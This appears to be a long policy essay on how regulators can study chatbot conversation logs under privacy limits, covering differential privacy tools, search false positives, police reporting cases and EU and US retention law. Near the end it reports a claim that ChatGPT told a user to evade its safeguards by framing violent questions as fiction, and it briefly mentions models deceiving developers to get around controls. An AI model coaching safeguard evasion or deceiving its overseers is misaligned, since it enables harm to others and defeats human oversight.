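Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many topics from the simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's descriptions. The ε values below don't include the privacy loss from choosing the keyword list.

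| Total ε | Topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 13 | 46% |
| 7 | 27% |
| 4 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at ε = 16 to about 300 at ε = 4. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the private version of k-means, which placed some central points so badly that no conversations were assigned to them. They suspect this method may drop some kinds of conversation more than others, but could not tell which kinds.

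Language models preferred Urania's descriptions to those from the simplified copy of Clio 62–70% of the time, but when a model scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. In one case, a user asked whether the model spoke Russian. The copy of Clio put this under Russian language support, while Urania's description was about AI-powered applications and open-source technology, possibly because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. Liu and colleagues think human judges might notice such losses more than the models did.

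Urania can do better with a large dataset and broad questions. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM ...*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used it to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They reported about 800 groups and 21 yes-or-no features, such as whether the user asked to remove an object, with a total ε of at most 0.04. Leaving δ aside, one person's conversation could make any result at most about 4% more likely. The groups averaged about 2,500 conversations, so their results could stay useful even with a lot of added noise. The team dropped groups with fewer than 50.

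These figures would not suit question C. With a total of ε = 0.04, even a single count would be accurate only to within about 75, and the regulator wants to divide 200 users into several kinds. If the provider ran Urania on its whole log instead, the 200 users would probably be merged into a broad group about health.

Urania protects only single conversations, so its guarantee is weaker for frequent users. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* explains that frequent users can affect the central points and counts of several groups. For a person with 25 conversations, ε = 0.04 per conversation becomes about ε = 1, and ε = 4 becomes ε = 100.

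### Fixing the categories in advance

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* proposes a method that can protect all of a user's conversations together. Before anyone analyses the log, the provider writes a list of concepts, such as "missed dose" or "child's dose". A program assigns each conversation to a few concepts, adds up each user's contributions and scales the result down if it exceeds a fixed limit. The system adds noise to the totals across users, and a model writes a summary from the noisy totals alone. An automatic check then rejects any summary that misquotes a number, reverses a comparison or mentions a concept the system did not release.

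The automatic check is useful because differential privacy does not make a summary accurate. A model could turn a private table into a false statement that most of the cases involved children. But the check compares the summary only with the noisy table, so it can't detect when the program has put conversations under the wrong concept.

Fixed concepts also let a regulator compare one period with another. Urania and Clio form new groups each time they run, so a group from before the update may have no exact counterpart afterwards.

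In the dosing example, the provider could assign each of the 200 affected users to one kind of request and publish a noisy count for each kind. No user would appear in two counts, so the whole table could use ε = 0.1 and each count would be accurate to within about 30. Suppose 120 users had asked about a child's dose, 50 about combining drugs and 30 about a missed dose. The regulator would see that children's doses were the main problem, but might not notice the missed doses.

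The drawback is that someone must think of the right categories beforehand. If the real cause was that the model confused milligrams with micrograms, categories based on who was asking would hide it. The provider could first let a few authorised people or a model look for patterns in the affected conversations, and then count the patterns they found. However, category names taken from those conversations could reveal information that the noise in the counts does not protect. A provider that wants the full guarantee would have to choose general names that it could have written without seeing the log.

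### How model-written categories can mislead an auditor

A summary that protects the privacy of everyone in the log can still give the regulator the wrong explanation. A model that has to answer a question about every conversation will give an answer even when there is almost no evidence for one. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of asking a model for each user's attitude to running. If a user asked for book recommendations, the model might infer that they prefer to sit still and therefore dislike running.

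Such answers could mislead an investigation. If the regulator asked what each affected user had done wrong, the model would find a fault in all 200, and the summary might attribute an error in the update to users' vague questions. Anthropic recommends letting the model answer that there is nothing notable, or using a separate filter to remove irrelevant conversations first. It strongly advises against drawing conclusions about harm from answers to a question that forces the model to name a problem every time.

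The wording of Clio's instructions adds another bias. They tell the model to describe harmful behaviour specifically and to slightly prefer categories that clearly describe it. This helps staff notice abuse, but it can also make ordinary behaviour sound alarming. According to Anthropic, the model may describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". It may also name a group after its most worrying conversations rather than its typical ones.

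The sizes of the groups are unreliable too. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, partly because small changes in how the model words its answers can split one topic into several. The system may also merge groups that would otherwise be too small to release. Each conversation goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If a regulator learned that 40% of the affected conversations were in a group about children's doses, that figure would not reliably measure how many conversations were about them. Anthropic recommends taking measurements by sorting conversations into predefined categories, and using the open-ended groups to understand what each category contains.

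Clio's published accuracy figures can give false confidence because they only measure how well it identifies topics. Tamkin and colleagues generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio put 94% of them under the right broad topic. It managed 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, although they think the quality of the artificial conversations explains part of the difference. Anthropic warns that nobody validated Clio on questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt, so these figures are weak evidence of whether it can recognise dangerous advice.

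A model may have the same fault it is supposed to find. If the provider's new version gave bad advice because it had learned a wrong dose, a closely related model might not flag the error. The provider should therefore check the model's judgements against a reliable medical reference or a pharmacist's opinion. METR did a similar check in Anthropic's pilot, where it wanted Claude to estimate how long programming tasks would have taken without AI. It first compared Claude's estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated.

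Mistakes are hard to notice when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic (2026) says its own staff usually refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside researchers could not do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat instead, where they could compare the model's answers with the original conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data because WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations. Anthropic withheld one full set of results from the Oxford team because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had distorted them.

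Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's short summaries by having people read 200 conversations, half random and half flagged as potentially harmful. The summaries were accurate for 96% of the conversations. Most of the errors came from long conversations about several subjects, where the model left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones.

The provider in the dosing example has only 200 affected users, so a few reviewers could read all the relevant conversations within days. They could then correct the model's categories, or write the answer to question C themselves and leave out anything that only one or two users had said. The provider still needs a language model to find the 200 among 10 million users, but then has much less reason to rely on the model's summary.

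## Reading and finding individual conversations

Questions D, E and F are about particular people, so a number or a summary isn't enough to answer them. In the invented dosing example, the regulator wants to read what the model and one hospitalised user said to each other (D), find the other 199 affected users (E), and learn who has ever discussed overdosing (F). Differential privacy works well for questions A and B but would make the answers to these three useless.

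### Why differential privacy cannot identify anyone

Suppose a program reports whether a particular person ever had a certain kind of conversation. The regulator wants it to flag the person 90% of the time when the conversation exists, so it may stay silent 10% of the time. If the program is differentially private with ε = 1 and δ = 0, removing the conversation can make silence at most e (about 2.72) times as likely:

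Pr[silent, no conversation] ≤ e × Pr[silent, conversation] = 2.72 × 0.10 ≈ 0.27

Pr[flag, no conversation] = 1 − Pr[silent, no conversation] ≥ 1 − 0.27 = 0.73

The program must therefore flag at least 73% of the people who never had such a conversation. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* gives this limit for any ε and δ. If the regulator used such a program for question E and found 180 of the 200 affected users, the list would also name about 7.3 million other people.

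*How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) proves that when one record decides the answer to a yes-or-no question, a differentially private program must often be wrong either when the record is there or when it is missing, however well it is designed. At ε = 1, it errs at least 27% of the time in one of the two cases.

The provider could choose a larger ε. To flag 99% of affected users and only 0.1% of the others, it would need an ε of at least 6.9, which lets one person's data make an answer 990 times as likely. An employee of the regulator who thought there was a 50% chance that a colleague was affected could then become 99.9% sure of it.

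Differential privacy is even less suitable for showing a transcript, because the interface would have to be almost as likely to show the same transcript if the hospitalised user had never used the model. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) describes finding unusual individuals and protecting privacy as "intrinsically conflicting tasks", and proposes counting them instead. Such a count would answer question A again. For questions D, E and F, the provider has to decide whose conversations someone may open, and for what purpose.

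### Lookup and search for people

In question D, the complaint identifies the conversation, so nobody has to examine other users' conversations to find it. The user has asked someone to investigate it and could have shown it to the regulator anyway.

A regulator investigating a complaint that a model gave a user the wrong dose doesn't need everything in the user's account. Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools on request. Only the activity logs would normally contain the user's words. The regulator could start with the conversation in the complaint and whatever the model read while writing its answer, such as a web page with the wrong dose. If the model had relied on something the user said a month earlier, the regulator would have a specific reason to open that earlier conversation too.

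Questions E and F both require searching for people. The search for E starts from a fault in the model and is meant to find people who need a warning. The search for F starts from something people said and produces a list of possible suspects, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory of contextual integrity, which describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the conditions under which it moves. If one of these changes, the flow needs a new justification. For example, permission to message users about bad advice they received does not justify giving the police a list of those users, even if the message and the list contain the same fact.

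### Cases near the boundary

Some requests don't fully fit either category. Suppose the hospitalised user is unconscious and can't complain. A doctor who knows what the patient took and has the account name from a relative can still identify one event and one account, so this is a lookup. But the patient hasn't agreed to it, and a controlling partner could invent an emergency to read someone's conversations. The provider should confirm the emergency with the hospital, give the doctor only what the model said about the drug, and tell the patient afterwards.

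It is harder to help someone who was harmed by another person's conversation with the model. Suppose a woman asks the model how much medicine to give her mother, and the mother falls ill. The mother has a real complaint, but the conversation is in her daughter's account. If the daughter agrees to share it, the regulator can look it up. If the mother doesn't know who asked, the provider would have to search every user's conversations for her name, and would also find whatever her friends and relatives had said about her. Anyone could use the same tool to find out who had been talking about them.

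A suspected bomb plot can lead to either kind of request. If the police have evidence against a named person and ask for that person's conversations, they are requesting a lookup, although suspicion of the user is a much weaker reason for one than the user's own complaint. If they know only that someone is planning an attack and ask who has discussed explosives, they are requesting a search for people. This is still true after an explosion, because the event doesn't identify an account. Courts already face similar requests when police seek warrants for everyone who searched for a certain term.

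### How many wrong people a search returns

Even without any noise for privacy, a search for people makes mistakes. Suppose the provider uses a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, to answer question E. It correctly flags 99% of the affected users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Received the dangerous advice | 200 | 198 |
| Did not receive it | 9,999,800 | about 10,000 |

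Only about one flagged user in 50 would have received the dangerous advice. The classifier is very accurate by ordinary standards, but so few users received the advice that false positives would far outnumber correct flags.

These figures are for a classifier that makes one decision per user. If it instead wrongly flagged 0.1% of conversations, and each user had 20 conversations, it would wrongly flag about 2% of users, or 200,000 people.

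The provider can reduce the errors by ignoring everyone who never used the faulty version of the model. Suppose 300,000 users had asked that version about medicines (another invented figure). At the same error rate, the classifier would wrongly flag about 300 of them. The real number would probably be higher, because the classifier is more likely to make mistakes in conversations about medicines than in ones about holidays.

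A pharmacist could also check the matches. Reading one conversation for each of the 10,200 flagged users would take about 340 hours, at two minutes per conversation. That would remove most of the errors, but a stranger would read private conversations from about 10,000 people whom the fault never affected. A second classifier would avoid this, but it might make the same mistakes as the first if the two were similar.

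F is worse in this respect because it has no faulty version or date to narrow the search. If the police used an equally accurate classifier to look for ten people who were planning an attack, they would get those ten and about 10,000 others. A mistake would also do more harm, because an innocent person might get a visit from the police, whereas an unaffected user in E gets an unnecessary warning.

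### Warnings that no official reads

The regulator wants the answer to question E so that someone can warn the affected users, but it doesn't need their names for this. The provider can run the classifier inside its own systems and message each flagged account, saying that a recent version of the model gave some incorrect advice about medicines and that the user should check any dose with a pharmacist. The regulator could approve the wording and receive a noisy count of the messages sent.

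With this approach, the 10,000 errors matter much less. A nurse who had asked a harmless question would read a two-sentence message and ignore it. The provider could set the classifier to flag more people, because missing an affected user is much worse than sending an unnecessary message.

The message can still expose the user. Families share accounts and devices, and an employer may be able to see messages sent to a work account. If "Your question about overdosing" appears on a locked phone, a partner could learn something the user had told nobody else. The service should therefore notify the user only that there is a safety message, and show the message after they log in.

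The provider must also avoid creating the list it was trying not to give the regulator. A file of every account that received the warning is a list of people who probably asked about drug doses, and an official could later demand it. The provider could delete each entry once the user has opened the message, but it would then be harder to prove that it had warned everyone.

Some users will never see the message because they have closed their accounts, stopped using the model, or already fallen ill. Telephoning would reach more people, but an employee would have to know who they were. A public announcement would need no search and could reach former users, although many people would assume it didn't concern them. For advice that could kill someone within days, the provider should probably do both.

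Some companies already send alerts without contacting the police. Cheon and colleagues describe an OpenAI feature that can alert a contact the user has chosen, and a Meta system that alerts parents if a teenager shows signs of distress. These alerts need more justification than a safety message because they go to someone other than the user. They still mainly lead to care rather than an investigation.

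### Protecting everyone except the targets

Several researchers have tried to keep a mathematical guarantee of privacy for most people while allowing a search to find a few, but each method removes protection from the people being searched for.

Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, divide a population into targets and protected people. An agency wants to find the targets, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease, using records of who has been in contact with whom. It doesn't know who is a target, but it can find out by investigating or testing someone, and it can afford only a limited number of these checks. The search works as follows:

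1. The agency starts with one known target and checks that person's contacts. Whenever it finds another target, it checks their contacts too.
2. When it runs out of contacts to check, it gives everyone it hasn't checked a score for closeness to the known targets, such as the number of contacts they share.
3. It adds random noise to the scores and checks people in order, highest first, until it finds a target in a new group.
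4. It then repeats the process from that target.

The noise limits how much any protected person's contacts can affect the final list of targets. Only moving from one group to another uses the privacy budget, so finding *k* groups uses (*k* − 1)ε of it, however many people the agency checks.

Kearns and colleagues tried this on a network of about 236,000 film actors, who were linked if they had appeared in the same film. The targets were simulated. When one group contained most of the targets, the private search found almost as many as an ordinary search, and an actor's links could make any result at most about 1.17 times as likely. When the targets were spread across many small groups, both searches found few of them.

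This method would not suit question E, because the 200 affected users probably don't know one another. A more basic problem is that Kearns and colleagues protect information about people's contacts, but not the fact that someone is a target or what a check reveals. They point out that an agency could satisfy their definition perfectly, with ε = 0, by checking everyone, because the list of targets would no longer depend on anyone's contacts. They reject this as too expensive and hard to defend. But in a chatbot log, checking someone means reading their conversations, so a provider that read all 10 million users' conversations to answer question F could meet the definition while violating everyone's privacy.

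One-sided differential privacy uses a rule to label each record sensitive or non-sensitive, and protects only the sensitive ones. *One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a building that tracks people's locations but hides anyone in the smokers' lounge. If the system shows no location for Bob, he must be in the lounge. To prevent this inference, the system also hides some non-sensitive records. *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) describes a version that releases each non-sensitive record with probability 1 − e^(−ε) and never releases a sensitive one. At ε = 1, it hides about 37% of the non-sensitive records, so Bob's location might be missing by chance.

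This could help a provider share ordinary conversations with researchers while holding back those about health. It would be much less helpful in the dosing example, where the regulator wants to see the sensitive conversations. The provider could label the 200 affected users' conversations non-sensitive and everyone else's sensitive, but then the people the model had harmed would be the only ones without protection. At ε = 1, the provider would release about 126 of the 200 in full, and releasing 99% of them would require ε = 4.6.

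The guarantee for sensitive records also assumes that the questioner knows of no connection between one person's record and anyone else's. Doudalis and colleagues give the extreme case in which either everyone's record is sensitive or nobody's is. A noisy count of the non-sensitive records would then reveal whether each person's record is sensitive.

Asif and colleagues reduce protection for people whose data is unusual. Their method protects every record that is normal, or would become normal if a few other records were added or removed. A record counts as an anomaly if very few others resemble it, and the more unusual it is, the less privacy it gets. But unusual conversations are often the most identifying. Someone who asked about a disease with 50 known patients would get little protection, although their question had nothing to do with the faulty update. A parent who received dangerous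 advice might have asked one of the most common questions in the log, in which case the search would not find them.

*Using Noisy Binary Search for Differentially Private Anomaly Detection* (Bittner, Sarwate and Wright, 2018) describes a way to find an unusual person by searching groups rather than checking people one at a time. The method resembles group testing, which was proposed during the Second World War to screen military recruits for syphilis by testing mixtures of several people's blood. The program divides people into two groups, gets a noisy answer about the highest anomaly score in each, and updates its estimate of where the unusual person is. It then repeats this with a different division. For 10 million users, it would need about 24 rounds with exact answers and more with noisy ones. Each round uses some of the privacy budget. The analysis assumes exactly one person to find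 and a known gap between that person's score and everyone else's. The dosing example has 200 people to find, and the classifier's errors show that no such gap exists.

### Who decides who loses protection

All these methods need someone to define who is unprotected. The mathematics works equally well whether "unprotected" means "is planning an attack", "received dangerous advice" or "has discussed overdosing". A government could change the definition without changing the software or the published ε.

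People can also get the wrong label. Kearns and colleagues assume that a check correctly shows whether someone is a target. If the provider used the classifier instead of that check, about 10,000 unaffected users would lose their protection along with the 198 affected ones, however small ε was for everyone else.

Kearns and colleagues mention law, policy and personal choice as ways to decide who is protected, but these are very different. A user who agrees to let a safety team read a conversation has knowingly given up some privacy, but someone a company secretly labels dangerous has not. For searches that could lead to an arrest, a legislature should define in advance who is protected, and an independent person should check each case before anyone outside the provider learns a name.

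AI companies currently make most of these decisions themselves. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that US law lets a provider tell the authorities about an emergency that threatens someone's life, but generally does not require it to. Cheon and colleagues studied 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI to find out when these companies would report a user without a request from the authorities. None disclosed exactly which facts would lead to a report or said it would tell the user afterwards. Only OpenAI said that a person made the decision. Its safety notice limited reports to imminent and credible risks to others, but its privacy policy allowed much broader sharing with governments, including to protect property.

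### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a user's conversations about gun violence several times. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, later explaining that it had found no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

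Later that month, OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that it had loosened its criteria. It said it could now report someone who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would report this account if it discovered it today. The minister then asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide again whether to refer it to the police, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). This was a real request to search for people, though only among messages that OpenAI had already flagged.

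OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary" but "grossly insufficient", The Next Web (2026) reported. Lawsuits filed in California that month allege that OpenAI overruled its safety experts, who had judged the risk credible, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026). British Columbia filed its own lawsuit in September. In late October, OpenAI was also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

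The shooting is the strongest recent argument for searching conversations. A conversation with a model may contain the only warning of an attack, and closing the account does not stop the person from carrying it out. De Mello Barreto adds that a banned user can move to another company's model. Many people would accept reviewers reading thousands of harmless conversations if the search could prevent eight deaths.

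However, OpenAI had already found the account and people had reviewed it, so it did not need a better search. As Cheon and colleagues point out, the failure concerned the threshold for telling the police. The case therefore supports clearer rules for reporting conversations that a provider has already found, and perhaps a duty to report them. It gives much less support to an interface that lets officials search everyone's conversations.

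A threshold is also hard to judge from a case whose outcome everyone knows. It would help to know how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025, and how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone. OpenAI has published neither figure. Without them, nobody can tell whether ten or ten thousand innocent people would be reported to the police under the new criteria for each dangerous one.

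### The case against searching

Reporting a user's messages to the police can also lead to the arrest of someone who posed no danger. In September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. She said she had been using Claude as a diary, according to a news report that Cheon and colleagues cite. The arrest may have prevented an attack, or she may only have been venting. Cheon and colleagues note that some laws on threats require the words to reach another person, and that it is unclear whether writing to a model meets that requirement.

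People who expect this may stop confiding in models, including those who need help. The evidence is indirect. Cheon and colleagues cite studies that found fewer visits to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles, and fewer searches for terms that might attract the government's attention, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance. They also cite evidence that fear of forced treatment leads some patients to hide suicidal thoughts from doctors. Nobody has yet shown how much reporting by AI companies changes what people tell a model.

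Searches are also easier to evade than they seem. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) describes a magazine article which claimed, without describing its sources, that ChatGPT had told the user how to get round its safeguards by presenting violent questions as fiction. Reviewers who treat all violent fiction as a warning sign will flag many novelists, but if they ignore it, a careful attacker can use fiction to avoid detection. An attacker can also run a model on their own computer, where no provider keeps a log.

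Cheon and colleagues propose a narrow exception instead of a general search. A company should report a user only if a person has reviewed the conversation and found a serious risk to someone's life or physical safety, normally one that is imminent and has an identifiable target. They would also allow a report if the user had made concrete preparations, such as buying a gun for an attack, but had not named a place or date. They would not allow a report on someone who wrote "I want to kill them" in anger, with no sign of a plan. The company should send only the relevant part of the conversation. A judge should decide separately whether prosecutors can punish the user for the words themselves.

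This seems a reasonable compromise, although it would still miss some attackers. It also depends on continuous scanning, which is itself a search for people. De Mello Barreto suggests limiting such scanning to specific signs of catastrophic crimes, banning the transfer of unflagged conversations, and preventing the police from using what they receive for other purposes. Without such limits, a system built to find bomb plots could soon be used to look for drug use.

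Question F would not qualify under these rules. Talking about an overdose does not threaten anyone else, and most people who talk about one are not in danger. Cheon and colleagues recommend directing users at risk of self-harm to crisis services instead of reporting them to the police, and OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring such cases to law enforcement. The model can offer help during the conversation, when the user is most likely to need it, without giving the regulator a list of names.

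## Retention: what providers must keep and who else can obtain it

Deleting conversations protects people from question F because nobody can search them afterward, but it also stops a regulator from counting or warning the affected users. Some laws require companies to keep records of what their AI systems did, and others require them to delete personal data they no longer need. Courts, police, contractors and the buyers of a bankrupt company may obtain the conversations and records a provider still has.

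### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires log-keeping only for systems it classes as high-risk, mainly AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and AI for sensitive uses such as hiring or policing (Annex III). *Article 12* (European Commission) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 19* (reproduced by activeMind.legal) requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals.

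Pustozerova and colleagues point out that these articles don't specify what to record about an agent's tool calls, memory or delegated tasks. Article 12 also refers to "events" rather than conversations, so a provider might argue that times, model versions and error codes are enough. That would be a weak argument for a system that gives medical advice, because nobody could trace a wrong dose without the text of the conversation.

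The duties to keep logs do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

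*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it, but does not require a log. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread breach of EU law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, cooperate with the authorities, and warn them before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. In the dosing example, the provider would be wise to save a copy of the faulty version before trying repairs.

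Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, as scheduled, but it seems to have had little practical effect so far. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and the exemption for older systems also covers reporting.

The European Commission's guidance on Article 73 was due by August 2025, but its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) came out that September, along with a reporting template. One aim of the reporting is to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns. However, authorities can't see a pattern from a report about one hospitalised user unless the provider has also looked for similar cases.

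A general chatbot is not necessarily high-risk, even if many people ask it about medicines. But the AI Act places a separate duty on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that it has since updated, the chapter on general-purpose models applies from August 2025 and enforcement starts in August 2026. The duty implies keeping some records but sets no minimum period for chat logs.

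If the provider's model fell under this rule, the hospitalised user's case would probably count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes serious harm to someone's health. The other 199 cases might not count until the advice hurt someone, because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, the definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Act required a report on the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face but may not require one for future incidents.

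California's SB 53 covers a narrower set of events at companies that develop the most advanced models. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a developer must report deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, when this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act defines reportable incidents the same way. The dosing example would probably fall outside both laws.

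| Rule | What it requires | Does it demand the raw log? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Record events and keep the logs for at least six months | The company must keep it, but not routinely hand it over |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents involving high-risk systems | No, only a report |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Track, document and report serious incidents involving the most powerful models | No, only a report |
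| AI Act, Article 75a | Obey the AI Office's orders and inspections | It can |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents | No, only a report |

The European Parliament and Council added Article 75a in the Omnibus, which gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can order these providers to retain any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance with the Act. Its inspectors can enter their premises and copy records, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on providers that refuse.

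Article 75a also says that information collected under it "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". This should stop the AI Office from passing a copied log to police who want the answer to question F. But the limit covers only information the AI Office has collected, so the police could still go to the provider with their own legal order.

### EU limits on what a provider can keep

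The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, still applies to these logs under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 5 of the GDPR allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). It sets no fixed period. A provider could probably justify keeping conversations for several weeks to investigate complaints, but would struggle to justify keeping everything for years in case a question came up.

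EU law also limits what governments can force companies to keep. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecoms companies store records of everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years. These records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court ruled that countries could not order such general retention even to fight serious crime. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allowed it for a limited time when a country faces a real and serious threat to national security, whether present or foreseeable. The court also accepted narrower measures, such as retention aimed at particular places or groups, and orders to preserve existing data quickly after a serious crime.

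These rulings concern telecoms and internet services, so they do not directly decide what an AI provider may keep, but they suggest that a law requiring every chatbot to store every conversation would be hard to defend. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the court said the retention law had not destroyed the essence of the right to privacy, partly because it did not give access to the content of communications. Chatbot logs consist largely of such content. The six-month rule in the AI Act is easier to defend because it covers only high-risk systems, requires records of how those systems worked, and does not override data protection law.

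### When a log counts as anonymous

A provider could try to avoid the GDPR's limits by making its log anonymous, because the GDPR does not cover anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a new draft test for this in July 2026. Public consultation on the draft closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy (2026). The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) use three criteria:

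1. **No record isolation.** The data contains no unique combination of details that belongs to one person.
2. **No linkage.** Nobody can match a record to one about the same person in another dataset.
3. **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about one person.

Data that meets all three is anonymous. If it fails one, the company must examine whether someone could actually single out a person. The chance must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero.

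A set of redacted conversations would almost certainly fail the first criterion, because few people have exactly the same conversation with a model. Counts are more likely to pass, but they can fail too. The EDPB gives the example of a company with salary totals in two separate reports, where a reader could work out one engineer's pay by subtracting one total from the other.

The inference criterion is close to the idea behind differential privacy. The EDPB suggests testing whether a conclusion about someone comes from their data by producing the results twice, once with that person's records and once without. If the conclusion is equally possible both times, it comes from knowledge about the wider population and does not make the data fail the criterion. The draft sets no threshold for how small the difference must be, so a provider that publishes noisy counts has no EDPB-approved ε to use.

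The EDPB also says, based on the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. Suppose the provider sends an independent university some redacted conversations about doses. The provider can still match them to accounts, so they remain personal data for the provider. They could be anonymous for the university if it has no realistic way to identify anyone.

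Several rules make this difficult. The provider must consider whether the recipient could identify people with help from others, such as a firm it hires. A contract that forbids identification does not count as a legal prohibition, and the recipient's lack of interest in identifying anyone is not a reliable defence. If the recipient is likely to pass the data to someone who can identify the users, the data is personal for the recipient too. Even if only one person in the dataset is identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the provider handles that person's records separately.

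A regulator may have a weaker case than the university for calling the data anonymous. The EDPB says that a legal right to obtain identifying information counts as a realistic way to identify people. If the regulator in the dosing example can order the provider to reveal who owns each account, redacted conversations are probably personal data when the regulator holds them, even if it never gives such an order. The regulator would then have to protect them as personal data.

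The EDPB notes that anonymisation does not contribute to storage limitation unless the company also deletes the original data. A provider that publishes anonymous statistics every week but keeps every conversation for ten years would still have to justify keeping the conversations that long.

### When US authorities can demand conversations

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches something people reasonably expect to be private. But in 1970s cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers, the Supreme Court held that people usually lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Applied strictly, this rule, called the third-party doctrine, would leave chatbot conversations unprotected by the Fourth Amendment, because users send them to the provider.

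Later rulings make that result less likely. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), which De Mello Barreto describes, a federal appeals court gave emails held by a company more protection than ordinary business records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a long record of where someone's phone has been, even though the phone company holds it. Courts have since considered how revealing the data is, how much of a person's life it covers, and whether the company collects it automatically and unavoidably.

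De Mello Barreto applies these factors to AI conversations. The conversations can directly reveal thoughts and relationships that could only be inferred from location data, and they cover more of people's lives as more people use chatbots. The argument is weakest on voluntariness, because users choose to type each question. Using AI may become less voluntary as companies build models into office software and phones, which people can't easily avoid.

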